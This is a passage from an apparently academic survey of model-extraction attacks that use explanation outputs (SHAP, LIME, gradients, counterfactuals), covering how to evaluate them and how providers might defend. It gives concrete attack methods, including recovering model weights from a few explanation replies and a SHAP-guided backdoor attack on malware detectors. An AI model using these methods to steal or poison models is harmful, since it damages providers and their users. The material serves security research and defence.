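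The next table gives mean fidelity in percent for five attacks with equal budgets, calculated from the results for individual targets. The continuous column covers Crop, Pendigits, Breast and Adult, although most of Adult's features are categorical.

| Attack | Explanation requests | Continuous | Categorical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, no edges | No | 63.9 | 78.6 |
| Service's ranking, no edges | Yes | 63.3 | 82.4 |
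| AUTOLYCUS, with service's ranking and edges | Yes | 72.7 | 83.6 |
| Random features, adversary's own edges | No | 73.7 | 82.8 |
| Cutpurse | No | 79.6 | 81.1 |

Cutpurse beat AUTOLYCUS by 6.9 points on the data sets with continuous features and lost to it by 2.5 on the categorical ones. Part of its lead comes from step size, because Cutpurse scales its steps to each feature while AUTOLYCUS moves by one unit. On continuous features, Cutpurse led by 5.5 points when both used scaled steps and by 4.0 when both used unit steps.

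This lead doesn't measure how much explanations help, because an adversary with access to them could add the same first two phases. The fourth row is a better comparison because its method keeps AUTOLYCUS's traversal and replaces everything that came from the service. Over all 30 targets, that method did 0.46 points better than AUTOLYCUS, with an interval from −1.25 to +2.19.

The explanation gain of AUTOLYCUS therefore depends on what the adversary may do without explanations. It is 7.5 points if, without them, the adversary may only change random features by one unit, and about −0.5 points if it may also compute quartiles of its own data. Reporting only the first figure would credit the service's explanations for information the adversary already had.

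The categorical column gives some evidence that rankings help. Without edges, LIME's ranking raised mean fidelity from 78.6% to 82.4%, and on the Mushroom random forest it added 14.7 points. The earlier test of LIME's ranking did not show this because both sides had edges. The adversary's own edges recovered most of the difference, even though they are meaningless for categories. They may have helped simply by making the attack jump to categories that a one-unit step would not reach.

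Cutpurse also needs a reasonable number of queries. With 100, it can use up to 55 on its first two phases and fall behind AUTOLYCUS. In the examples the paper plots, it was ahead by the 250-query mark.

### Assumptions behind the result

Three assumptions about the adversary limit the result of these experiments: it has inputs from the target's own domain, it receives class probabilities, and it trains a surrogate of the same family as the target, such as a decision tree to copy a decision tree.

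The test with missing classes showed that in-domain inputs matter most. An adversary with no data could not compute quartiles, and might find the service's edges useful because they indicate what ordinary inputs look like.

As printed, the Cutpurse algorithm uses probabilities only to filter the inputs from the first phase, and its boundary search needs only labels. But probabilities make some of the targets easy to copy by other means. Tramèr and colleagues' equation-solving method needs only $d+1$ queries for a logistic regression, and the same number is enough in the standard multiclass form, where each query gives one equation for every class but one. Crop has seven features, so eight queries with unrounded probabilities would recover the model exactly, whereas Cutpurse reached 91.6% fidelity on that target with a budget of 1,000. The comparison between AUTOLYCUS and Cutpurse on logistic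 regressions is therefore between two inefficient attacks.

The shared model family probably raises fidelity for every attack in the table. It is unclear whether it favours the attacks without explanations, because no experiment varied this factor. The study includes no neural networks, and the authors limit their conclusions to default LIME and SHAP on tabular classifiers.

### Explanation maps for services that return none

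An adversary can also compute explanations itself, with an explainer of its own choice. It can draw on two sources, which differ in cost.

One way for an adversary to get explanations is to run LIME or KernelSHAP against the service from outside, since both need only a model's outputs. Each evaluation is then a query. At the 5,000 samples per explanation that Ribeiro and colleagues used, a budget of 1,000 queries is too small for even one explanation. With 50 image patches and 100 samples, the explanations are coarser, but the same budget is enough for ten. The adversary could instead use those queries to get labels for 1,000 different images.

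The other source of explanations is a surrogate the adversary has already trained. Explaining it takes no queries to the target, and the adversary can use any method, including those that need gradients. But the explanation describes the surrogate, so it resembles an explanation of the target only as far as the surrogate already resembles the target.

XaMEA, which Yan, Huang and colleagues presented in *Explanation Leaks* (2023), is the main extraction attack that uses explanations of this kind. It copies image classifiers by training a surrogate on the target's predictions and explanation maps, so the surrogate also learns which parts of an image matter. Allana and colleagues list the maps as input gradients, Grad-CAM, MASK and LIME, which include methods that need gradients and others that perturb the input. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the maps helped most on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

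Yan, Huang and colleagues also attacked services that return no explanations, using maps that the adversary derived. The two reviews describe the outcome differently, and neither gives figures for the comparison. Oksuz and colleagues write that derived maps preserve "part of the advantage", while Allana and colleagues write that the attack was as accurate as it was against services with explanations. Both could be right if the surrogates had similar accuracy but different fidelity. If Allana and colleagues are right, the service's own maps improved accuracy no more than the derived maps did. If only part of the advantage survived, the lost part is an estimate of how much more the service's maps helped.

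A map derived from the adversary's own surrogate can't contain new facts about the target, because it is computed from replies the adversary already has. It may still improve training, as predicting randomly chosen words did for one of Pruthi and colleagues' surrogates. A run with maps shuffled between images would test for this effect. Maps computed from extra predictions by the target do contain new information, so a fair comparison has to give the attack without maps the same number of extra queries.

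Model inversion, a related privacy attack in which the adversary reconstructs a private image from the model's output, shows the same pattern. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* that explanations improved the reconstructions. Oksuz and colleagues report that reconstructed explanations from the adversary's own surrogate could also improve the attack when the target released only predictions. This supports the idea that derived explanations can be useful, but it gives no estimate of their effect on fidelity, because the adversary wants to recover the input rather than copy the model.

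### Explanations that the adversary can't replace

Quartiles were easy to replace because they don't depend on the target. No amount of background data can determine the exact gradient of an unknown network, since that gradient depends entirely on the target.

An adversary can estimate a gradient from predictions, but doing so by changing one feature at a time takes about 3,072 extra queries for a single CIFAR-10 image. This removes the advantage of receiving gradients from the service, which is that one query replaces many.

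A gradient from the adversary's own surrogate can't replace the target's gradient in an attack like MEGEX. In the single-output case, the generator follows the difference between the two, $\nabla f-\nabla\hat f$. If the adversary substitutes $\nabla\hat f$ for $\nabla f$, the difference is zero for every input and the generator learns nothing.

SHAP scores can also be hard to replace when the adversary uses their values. In *Cutpurse*, SHAP rankings for logistic regression, one of the five target families, did worse on average than random choice. Yet two SHAP replies can reveal every weight of such a model to an adversary who knows how the service computed the scores. AUTOLYCUS keeps only the order of the scores. Magara and colleagues note that their test doesn't cover other uses of the scores, such as choosing step sizes or deciding where to query.

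The finding that explanations were dispensable therefore applies to attacks that make little use of them, and these attacks also need the least knowledge of the explainer. An adversary that receives only labels and SHAP scores has much to gain from identifying the method, because it cannot easily compute the same scores itself.

An adversary can partly replace counterfactuals with label queries. Given two inputs of different classes, it can find a point close to the decision boundary in eight or ten label queries, as Cutpurse does, and use that point as a labelled example in place of a counterfactual. But it can't tell whether this is the nearest such point to the query, and the exact attacks on linear models and trees need the nearest one. The Tree Reconstruction Attack also relies on the service to report when a region contains no counterfactual. An adversary with only predictions can't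 be sure of this however many times it queries the region, because it might have missed a small pocket with a different label.

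## How to measure the cost of a wrong guess

Let $F(t,a)$ be the surrogate's fidelity when the target runs explainer $t$ and the adversary assumes explainer $a$. The fidelity lost by wrongly assuming $a$ is $F(t,t)-F(t,a)$. No published extraction study seems to have measured this loss for a full set of explainers. The usual notation makes it easy to overlook. In their general formula for explanation-guided attacks, Zhao and colleagues write $E_{\mathcal{M}}$ and $E_{\mathcal{M}'}$ for the explanations of the target and the copy, with no separate symbol for the adversary's guess.

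### Crossing the explainers

To measure how much a wrong guess lowers fidelity, an evaluator runs the attack for every pair of $t$ and $a$. Every run uses the same trained target, query inputs, query budget, surrogate architecture and random seeds. The next table gives made-up fidelities for an attack that reaches 80% without explanations.

| Target runs | Adversary assumes input gradient | Adversary assumes Integrated Gradients | Adversary assumes SHAP |
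|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 90 | 85 | 84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 83 | 86 | 81 |
| SHAP | 80 | 79 | 82 |

If the evaluator filled in only the column for the input gradient, they would overestimate how much a wrong guess lowers fidelity. Fidelity in that column drops from 90% to 83% when the target uses Integrated Gradients and to 80% when it uses SHAP. An adversary who correctly assumed Integrated Gradients would reach only 86%, and one who correctly assumed SHAP only 82%. The wrong guess therefore accounts for three points of the first drop and two of the second. The rest of each drop arises because those explanations help less even when the adversary reads them correctly.

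When the service returns Integrated Gradients explanations, an adversary loses five points by assuming SHAP and three by assuming the gradient. This row alone can't show whether SHAP is a worse match for Integrated Gradients or a poor explainer to run on a surrogate whatever the service returns. It also can't show whether the service would leak less with another explainer.

With all four cells for two explainers $A$ and $B$, the evaluator can remove both effects:

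$$\tfrac12\big[F(A,A)+F(B,B)-F(A,B)-F(B,A)\big]$$

Each explainer appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign on both the target and the surrogate, so its general leakiness and usefulness cancel. For the gradient and SHAP, the result is $(90+82-84-80)/2=4$ points. The other two pairs also give 4 because the table was built that way. In real data, explainers that rank features almost identically should give a result near zero.

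EGSteal fills one column of such a table, since its surrogate always runs Graph-CAM. Ma and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM and a gradient method defined on the last-layer node features, so crossing all three methods would add six cells. Filling those cells with five seeds and four data sets would require training 120 surrogates. This is feasible because the surrogates in *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* have three layers of 128 units, and each experiment ran on a single graphics card.

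The way the evaluator tunes the explanation weight $\lambda$ can spoil the comparison. Tuning it with matched explainers and keeping that value for every cell measures how much a wrong guess hurts an adversary who trusts it. If the evaluator tunes $\lambda$ separately in each cell, the result is the harm to an adversary who checks its guess, which is usually smaller. The comparison can also suffer if the attack uses explanations to choose its queries, because the inputs will then differ between cells and the evaluator can fix only the starting inputs and the query budget.

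Existing guidance covers parts of this design. Oksuz and colleagues call for experiments that change only the explanation channel, which would fill in the diagonal and the 80% baseline. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, recommend an ablation for every new attack parameter, and the assumed explainer is such a parameter. Their threat model covers the adversary's data, the target's architecture and outputs, pre-trained models and the query budget, but not the adversary's knowledge of the explainer.

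### Three controls

Explanations can improve a surrogate even if it learns nothing about the target from them. To test whether it learned anything from them, the evaluator replaces the target's explanations and keeps the rest of the attack the same.

| Replacement | What the surrogate still receives | What a gain over this control means |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Labels, with the same queries and training | Explanations helped, for whatever reason |
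| Shuffled: the explanation of another input | Realistic values and typical patterns | It matters which explanation belongs to which input |
| The same explainer, run on an unrelated model | Patterns that come from the input and the explainer | The explanations carried information about this target |

Research on visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images, shows why the shuffled control is needed. The HINT method trains the model so that its gradients rank image regions as people do, much as EGSteal aligns rankings of atoms. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, measured accuracy on a test set whose answers are distributed differently from those in training. HINT raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% with people's importance scores, to 48.0% with those scores reversed, and to 48.1% with random scores.

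They attribute the gain to regularisation, meaning that the extra task stopped the model from fitting the training answers too closely. A model trained with a simple penalty that used no importance scores reached 48.9% accuracy. HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% on a version of the data with the same answer distribution in training and testing.

Shuffling the explanations sometimes removes only part of the gain from using them. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), language models learned to rate text from examples that included written explanations. Most kinds of randomised explanation worked better than no explanations, and real explanations worked better still. If the paper had compared only real explanations with none, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from their content.

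The evaluator can shuffle explanations among inputs with the same predicted label, which preserves whatever is typical of that label, or across all inputs, which removes it. If the attack does as well with explanations shuffled within labels as with real ones, the details of individual explanations did not improve the surrogate.

The unrelated model is useful because shuffling also destroys any resemblance between an explanation and its input. Integrated Gradients from a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero on any model, so its map of a handwritten digit partly traces the digit. A network with random weights produces such traces but contains no information about the target. A network trained on the same task is a weaker control because it has learned some of the same features. It is still worth running because it shows what an adversary could compute without the service,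 as *Cutpurse* did with bin edges.

These controls can change what we conclude about a wrong guess. Suppose an attack reaches 86% with the right guess, 84% with a wrong one and 80% without explanations. The wrong guess seems to preserve four of the six points that explanations add. But if explanations of a random network, used with the same wrong guess, also give 84%, the surrogate learned nothing specific to the target from the service's explanations.

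With three explainers, running the shuffled and unrelated-model controls for all nine pairs makes 28 conditions in total, including one without explanations. An evaluator with less computing power can run the controls only for the pairs that appear to show a gain.

### Wrong settings under the right name

An adversary who knows the method's name can still assume the wrong settings. In the running example, $f(x)=3x_1-2x_2+0.5$, and the features are independent with means 1 and 3 and variance 1. Suppose the service runs Integrated Gradients with the feature means as the baseline, while the adversary runs it on the surrogate with a baseline of zero. With squared error in both loss terms and $\lambda=1$, the surrogate's weights are about $(2,-0.36)$ instead of $(3,-2)$, and its fidelity is 86%. Training on predictions alone would give 100%. The wrong baseline lowers fidelity almost as much as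 mistaking SHAP for a gradient, which gave 84% under the same loss.

The evaluator should therefore cross settings in the same way as methods. Useful pairs of values include:

- **Baseline:** a black image and an average image.
- **Background data:** the target's training data and the adversary's auxiliary data.
- **Smoothing:** none and 25 noisy copies.
- **Sign:** signed scores and magnitudes.
- **Normalisation:** raw scores and scores divided by their total magnitude.

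All of these except background data apply to Integrated Gradients. Two values for each of four settings make 16 versions of the explainer and 256 pairs of true and guessed versions. Changing one setting at a time needs only 13 of these pairs: one in which everything matches, and three more for each setting.

Some mismatches disappear if the adversary compares less of the explanation. For example, normalisation doesn't matter under a ranking loss. An adversary unsure about signs can compare only magnitudes, which discards information but avoids penalising a correct surrogate for a mismatch in signs. An evaluation that leaves out adversaries who do this will overstate the disadvantage of not knowing the settings.

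### Fidelity curves and retrained targets

How much a wrong guess hurts an attack can depend heavily on the query budget. In *Cutpurse*, the gap between AUTOLYCUS with and without the service's bin edges grew from 19.9 to 38.0 points on one decision tree as the budget increased. EGSteal's lead over a surrogate trained on labels shrank with more queries. Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against queries and comparing how many queries each attack needs to reach a fixed fidelity. For example, if the matched attack reaches 85% after 400 queries and the mismatched one after 600, the wrong guess added 200 queries.

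Each comparison also needs several trained targets. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reports 180 attack configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers, with accuracies from 91.8% to 97.1%. Surrogates copied a target's correct predictions much better than its mistakes, so a more accurate target allows higher fidelity. A researcher who runs Grad-CAM on one network and LIME on another could mistake this effect for a difference between explainers.

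The solution is to retrain the target several times, run every cell of the table on each version, and analyse the differences between cells within each version. If those differences have a standard deviation of two points across versions, the 95% interval around the mean difference is about ±1.4 points with ten targets and ±2.5 with five.

*Cutpurse* follows this plan with ten targets. It applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether one direction dominates, and then corrects for the number of comparisons. With ten pairs, the smallest two-sided p-value this test can produce is 0.002. With five pairs it is 0.0625, so a study with five runs per cell can't reach the usual 5% threshold on this test, however large the effect.

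Reporting the best of several surrogates would distort the table. If fidelity varies between training runs with a standard deviation of two points, the best of ten runs is on average three points above the mean. This gap is larger in cells where training is less stable, which could hide part of the fidelity lost to a mismatch.

Explanation agreement belongs in a separate column, because a surrogate can imitate explanations without copying predictions. Unlike the adversary, the evaluator can also run the target's real explainer on the surrogate and measure agreement. If agreement is high under the assumed explainer but low under the real one, the surrogate has learned to produce similar-looking scores by different means.

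### Signs of a wrong guess

An adversary has no crossed table, but it can monitor its own training. If it guesses the wrong explanation method, the explanation loss may fall while agreement with the target's labels on held-out inputs stays flat or falls. The linear example in which the adversary mistakes SHAP scores for gradients shows this exactly, again with squared error in both loss terms.

| Explanation weight $\lambda$ | Surrogate's weights | Explanation loss | Held-out fidelity |
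|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, −2) | 26.0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | (2.73, −1.82) | 23.7 | 98% |
| 1 | (1.5, −1) | 16.3 | 84% |
| 10 | (0.27, −0.18) | 13.1 | 76% |

The explanation loss halves as the surrogate gets worse, and the best weight $\lambda$ on that loss is zero. If the adversary had used the target's explanation method, a perfect copy of the target would have remained the best solution at every $\lambda$.

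EGSteal produced a similar pattern on the AIDS molecules when the target ran PGExplainer. Explanation agreement rose by about 70 points on a scale from −100 to 100, while fidelity fell by 1.55.

A best weight of zero can mean that the adversary guessed the wrong explainer, or that it guessed correctly but the explainer's output contains nothing useful. The adversary should ignore the explanations in both cases, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. A decline at high $\lambda$ doesn't mean much by itself either, since it can also happen with matched explainers.

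### What the check costs

Extraction normally includes comparing the surrogate with the target on held-out queries, and *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) lists this comparison as the attack's final step. If the adversary also uses the target's replies to those queries to decide whether to keep the explanation term, the only losses from a wrong guess are the queries used for the check and an occasional wrong decision about the term.

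The two surrogates should face the same held-out inputs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons in general, because two models' scores on the same question are correlated and pairing reduces the noise. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of inputs needed. Let $\delta$ be the difference in fidelity and $d$ the share of inputs on which exactly one surrogate agrees with the target. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference,

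$$N=\frac{7.85\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Across 40 comparisons of language models, Kotawala found that the paired calculation typically required less than half as many items as the unpaired one.

The next table shows the formula's results for two surrogates. The calculation assumes that on 3% of inputs only the weaker surrogate agrees with the target, and that on a separate share, equal to 3% plus the difference in fidelity, only the stronger one does. The last two columns are for an adversary who keeps whichever surrogate matches more of 100 held-out replies.

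| Difference in fidelity | Inputs needed for a reliable test | Chance of keeping the better surrogate | Average loss from wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 120 | Over 99% | Under 0.1 points |
| 5 points | 340 | 94% | 0.3 points |
| 2 points | 1,560 | 76% | 0.5 points |
| 1 point | 5,490 | 65% | 0.4 points |

An evaluator needs over 1,500 inputs to show that a two-point difference exists. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) similarly suggests at least 1,000 questions for new language-model evaluations. The adversary needs far fewer, because it is likely to choose wrongly only when the two surrogates are almost equally good. With 100 replies, the average loss from choosing wrongly is at most about half a point.

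After choosing a type of surrogate, the adversary can retrain it on all its replies, including those to the 100 queries. With a small budget, it can use cross-validation, dividing the replies into five groups and holding out each in turn. This takes more training but no extra queries. On the AIDS dataset of 2,000 molecules, EGSteal's adversary sent about 240 queries, so each group would contain about 48 replies.

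Attack papers should count these replies. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that the query budget ideally include any validation set labelled by the target. The experiments in *Attackers Can Do Better* use 5,000 validation images and training budgets as small as 1,000. If the target labels all the validation images, the smallest attack sends 6,000 queries rather than 1,000.

An adversary who extracts the model by solving equations can check a guess with even fewer queries when the service returns numerical scores. The adversary who mistook SHAP scores for the linear model's weights would discover the mistake with one extra query at $(1,3)$.

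The check protects less well when the guess determines which queries the adversary sends, because the adversary has already used them by the time a generator or search fails. Such an adversary can run a small pilot first, but a wrong guess then still wastes at least the pilot's queries.

### Guessing without a check

Some adversaries can't check their guess, for example because they have only a fixed set of stolen reports or have already lost access to the service. Whether such an adversary should use the explanations depends on how likely its guess is to be right.

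EGSteal's results on AIDS give a worked illustration. Fidelity rose by 5.60 points when the target ran Graph-CAM, as the attack assumed, and fell by an average of 1.35 when it ran GNNExplainer or PGExplainer. If $p$ is the probability that the guess is right, using the explanations pays on average when

$$5.60\,p>1.35\,(1-p),\quad\text{so}\quad p>\frac{1.35}{6.95}\approx0.19$$

An adversary choosing blindly among five equally likely explainers has a probability of 0.20 and would just about break even.

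The break-even probability is too uncertain to report to two decimal places. The surrogate without explanations averaged 87.65% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 1.69 points, which is larger than the 1.35-point loss. If we treat the runs as independent, the loss has a standard error of about 0.85 points, and a range of two standard errors either way puts the break-even probability between 0 and 0.44. Ma and colleagues used the same five seeds throughout, so pairing the individual results might give a tighter estimate, but we can't calculate it from the published means and standard deviations.

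The result also depends on which wrong guesses are counted. When the adversary wrongly assumed Graph-CAM and the target ran Grad-CAM or the gradient method based on last-layer node features, fidelity rose by 4.50 and 0.75 points, respectively. Averaged over all four mismatched explainers, fidelity rose by 0.64 points, so using the explanations improves fidelity on average whatever the value of $p$. These figures also come from a single column of the crossed table, so they combine the effect of the wrong guess with differences in how much each explainer reveals.

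With the same numbers and the assumptions of the previous table, an adversary that checked its guesses on 100 held-out replies would abandon most bad guesses and keep most good ones. Its average loss when wrong would fall from 1.35 to about 0.4 points, its average gain when right would be about 5.3 points, and the break-even probability would drop from 0.19 to about 0.07.

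## Whether hiding the explanation method protects a service

A provider can make the adversary guess the explanation method by not disclosing it. How much this protects the service depends on how long the method stays secret and what the adversary loses by not knowing it.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key should need to be secret, because an army can replace a key easily but not a whole system. Security engineers now apply this principle to much more than ciphers.

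The model is the secret worth protecting in a prediction service, and the explainer is part of the system around it. The explainer would also make a poor secret key. Ten methods with 20 combinations of settings each give 200 possibilities, or less than eight bits, while a modern encryption key has at least 128. The background data behind SHAP scores are harder to guess, but in the linear example an attacker needed only two replies to work out the feature means, the only part of those data that mattered. A provider also can't replace its explainer as freely as a key, because customers would see their explanations change.

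A provider that follows Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the adversary knows the explanation method and its settings, which is level 4 on the ladder of knowledge. It treats secrecy only as a delay, which it can measure by the extra queries the adversary needs. That delay can be as short as one query for a linear model, or about 100 held-out replies in an alignment attack.

A short delay can still be useful if the provider replaces its model often or notices the probing. The queries that help identify an explainer are unusual: an input of all zeros, the same input twice, or two almost identical inputs. Legitimate users typically send ordinary inputs and attackers often don't, and Zhao and colleagues describe defences based on this kind of difference.

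### The case for assuming less

The argument against always assuming the most capable and knowledgeable adversary is that real adversaries often know less and can do less than the ones in papers. A provider that makes this assumption might withdraw explanations its customers need, to guard against an attack nobody could carry out.

The Tree Reconstruction Attack needs the nearest counterfactual inside a box that the caller chooses. *Cutpurse* says that deployed explanation services rarely satisfy this assumption. MEGEX similarly assumes that the service returns a signed gradient for every class.

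Both examples, however, exaggerate what the service returns, not what the adversary knows about it. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require a provider to assume that its service returns more than it does. The provider can check its own replies, which change only if it changes them, but it can't check what an adversary has learned from a former employee, a manual or a few test queries. It therefore makes sense to assume that the adversary knows the explanation method but receives only what the service actually returns.

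Partial-knowledge models are still useful for estimating current risk and for deciding which defence to build first. They also make an attack paper more convincing, because an attack that works at level 1 will work for more adversaries than one that needs level 4. A defence is more convincing when tested at level 4, because if it stops that adversary it should also stop one who knows less. A defence tested only at level 1 may fail as soon as someone identifies the explanation method.

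The full-knowledge assumption matters most before a provider releases any explanations. An adversary can store the replies and reinterpret them later, so if the method leaks, the provider can't protect the explanations it has already sent.

### How secret the method is in practice

Many organisations use explainers that come with a cloud platform, and the platforms publish lists of these explainers. The table describes three platforms based on their public documentation in 2025.

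| Platform | Documented explainers | Settings the customer can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Google Vertex AI | Sampled Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, XRAI | Baseline, number of paths or steps, smoothing |
| Amazon SageMaker Clarify | KernelSHAP | Baseline, number of samples, random seed, whether to use log-odds |
| Microsoft Responsible AI dashboard | SHAP values from a simpler model that imitates the target; DiCE counterfactuals | Number of counterfactuals, features that may change |

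XRAI is a method for images that adds up Integrated Gradients scores over regions.

An adversary who learns which platform a service runs on can narrow the explanation method down to a few candidates. The settings are harder to find out because each customer chooses its own, but the adversary can guess them if the customer keeps the defaults. Vertex AI's replies also included the model's output at the baseline, so an adversary would not have to work out that constant.

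The adversary can also rent the same platform, as Tramèr and colleagues did, and run every explainer on its own model to learn what each one's output looks like. Researchers have already designed attacks on specific documented methods. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack that reconstructed customers' private inputs from Shapley values was tested on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM.

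Microsoft's dashboard, by contrast, shows explanations to the team that builds the model, so an outside adversary would normally see them only if someone shared or leaked a report.

A provider that writes its own explainer can keep the method secret for longer. But its developers know the method, and the business customers who have to interpret the scores may know it too.

### What European law requires providers to disclose

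A provider in the European Union may have to explain a decision even if it wants to keep its explainer secret. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, also known as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

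The CJEU held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* adds that handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it, but that telling the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data may be appropriate. If the company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

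The ruling is about how the company reached its decision. An explainer run afterwards to find out which features mattered isn't part of that procedure, so the company probably doesn't have to name it. However, a SHAP score compares a customer with the average of some background data, and a customer may not be able to understand or challenge the score without knowing that. This would be a reason to disclose the comparison, and an adversary could often infer the method from it. The ruling doesn't appear to settle whether the company must disclose it.

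Under a second right, in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision that relies on certain high-risk AI systems can ask the organisation using the system for an explanation. The text on the European Commission's website (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*) requires the organisation to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, but doesn't mention explanation methods. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would require clear reasons, but not necessarily the name of the method used to produce them.

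On its face, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The article's practical effect is less clear because the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, until 2 December 2027 for the systems that Article 86 covers (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The amended Act also exempts many systems already in use before the high-risk rules apply, unless their design changes significantly. A lender with an older system might therefore owe an explanation under the GDPR but not under Article 86.

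Both rights therefore cover the reasons for a decision and probably not the name of the explanation method. They limit a provider's ability to withhold explanations but don't require it to attach one to every reply. A lender can explain a refusal to the person it refused without offering explanations to anyone who sends 1,000 made-up applications.

### Five defences compared

The next table compares five measures a provider might take. Few experiments have tested these measures against extraction, so the second and third columns are mostly inferred from how the attacks work.

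| Measure | Attacks it hinders | Attacks it hardly affects | Cost to honest users | Extraction test with an adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not naming the method | Solving for weights, explanation alignment | Second output, counterfactuals as labelled examples | Scores are hard to interpret | None known |
| Rotating or mixing methods | Explanation alignment, second output | Solving for a linear model's weights | Similar people may get different reasons | None known |
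| Returning ranks or masks | Solving for weights, MEGEX | Alignment with a ranking loss, XSTEAL | No sizes, and often no signs | XSTEAL, designed for masks |
| Adding noise | Exact recovery of parameters | Attacks that average over many replies | Less reliable explanations | None known for attributions |
| Withholding explanations | Attacks that need the target's own gradients or counterfactuals | Attacks that use only predictions | No reasons with the prediction | *Cutpurse*, for LIME on tabular data |

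Withholding the method's name takes the provider no effort, but it leaves honest users in the position of an adversary at level 1. In the running example, $f(x)=3x_1-2x_2+0.5$, SHAP gives $x_2$ a score of 4 at the input $(2,1)$. A customer might take this to mean that a higher $x_2$ would help, when it would actually lower the output. An adversary can test its interpretation with more queries, but a customer who receives one explanation usually can't, so the customer may stay misled for longer.

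### Rotating and mixing methods

No study published as of 2026 seems to have tested extraction from a service that rotates its explainers or picks them at random. The linear example shows how an adversary might respond.

Suppose the service picks one of three explainers at random for each request: the input gradient, Integrated Gradients from zero, or SHAP. As before, the prediction minus the sum of the scores is always 0.5 for Integrated Gradients and −2.5 for SHAP, and the input gradient is always the same. The adversary can therefore sort the replies by method without knowing the methods' names.

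An adversary can recover the weights from two replies by the same method, as long as the two inputs differ in every feature. If the service rotates among three methods, any four queries include two replies from the same one. Rotation therefore raises the number of queries needed to copy this model from two to at most four.

Rotating among explanation methods can even help the adversary. If a service that ran only Grad-CAM adds input gradients to the rotation, an adversary can use some of its replies in Milli and colleagues' attack. If the service picks a method anew for each query, an adversary can also send the same input repeatedly and collect every method's explanation of it.

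Averaging the methods leaves nothing to sort. Suppose the service returns the average of the gradient and the SHAP scores.

| Input | Prediction | Gradient | SHAP | Average returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4.5 | (3, −2) | (3, 4) | (3, 1) |
| (1, 2) | −0.5 | (3, −2) | (0, 2) | (1.5, 0) |

From the second input to the first, $x_1$ rises by 1 and its score rises by 1.5, while $x_2$ falls by 1 and its score rises by 1. Dividing each score's change by its feature's change gives $(1.5,-1)$, which is half the true weights. With those weights the prediction would rise by 2.5 between the two inputs, but it rises by 5, so the adversary doubles them and gets $(3,-2)$. The adversary has now copied the weights in two queries without knowing which methods the service mixed or in what proportions.

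A deep network has no fixed weights to solve for, so rotating explanation methods might protect it more. Surrogates trained by explanation alignment would receive contradictory targets, and a second output trained on the explanations would have to learn several kinds of map at once. But an adversary that could sort the replies by method could give each method its own output. The harm to users is easier to predict. Explanation methods often disagree about which features matter most, so two applicants with nearly identical records could receive different reasons for the same refusal.

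### Ranks and masks

Returning only the order of the features removes the numbers that an adversary needs to solve for the weights, but the order still reveals something about them. In the running example, SHAP scores $x_1$ at $3(x_1-1)$ and $x_2$ at $-2(x_2-3)$, so the order of the two features flips along the line $3x_1+2x_2=9$. An adversary can search for points on this line and work out the ratio of the weights from its slope. Each search takes about ten queries, which is about as many as it takes to search for the model's decision boundary with ordinary labels, so returning only the order removes almost all of the explanation gain for this target.

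Replacing explanation scores with ranks or yes-or-no masks protects much less against attacks that don't use the scores' numerical values. EGSteal's ranking loss would work just as well on ranks as on scores. XSTEAL needs only a yes-or-no mask, so it comes closest to an adaptive test of this defence. But Nimase and colleagues didn't also run XSTEAL with full scores, so we don't know how much fidelity the adversary loses by seeing only masks.

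Users lose the size of each effect and, in many formats, its direction. A refused applicant would learn that income mattered more than debt, but not how much more.

### Noise and XRAND

Independent noise is easy to remove if the service adds new noise to each reply. Averaging 100 replies to the same input cuts the noise to a tenth. The service can prevent this by always returning the same reply to the same input, but an adversary attacking a linear model can then compare inputs that are farther apart. If the noise on each SHAP score has a standard deviation of 1, the adversary can use two inputs that are 10 units apart in $x_1$ to estimate the weight of $x_1$ with a typical error of 0.14, compared with a true value of 3.

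*XRAND* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) takes a more careful approach, with a formal guarantee, to defending malware detectors against a *backdoor attack*. The adversary collects SHAP explanations and adds them up to find the features that most strongly mark a file as harmless. It then submits harmless files containing a particular combination of those features, the trigger, in the hope that the provider will train on them. If the attack succeeds, the detector lets through any malware that contains the trigger.

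XRAND hides which features are at the top of that list, in two steps:

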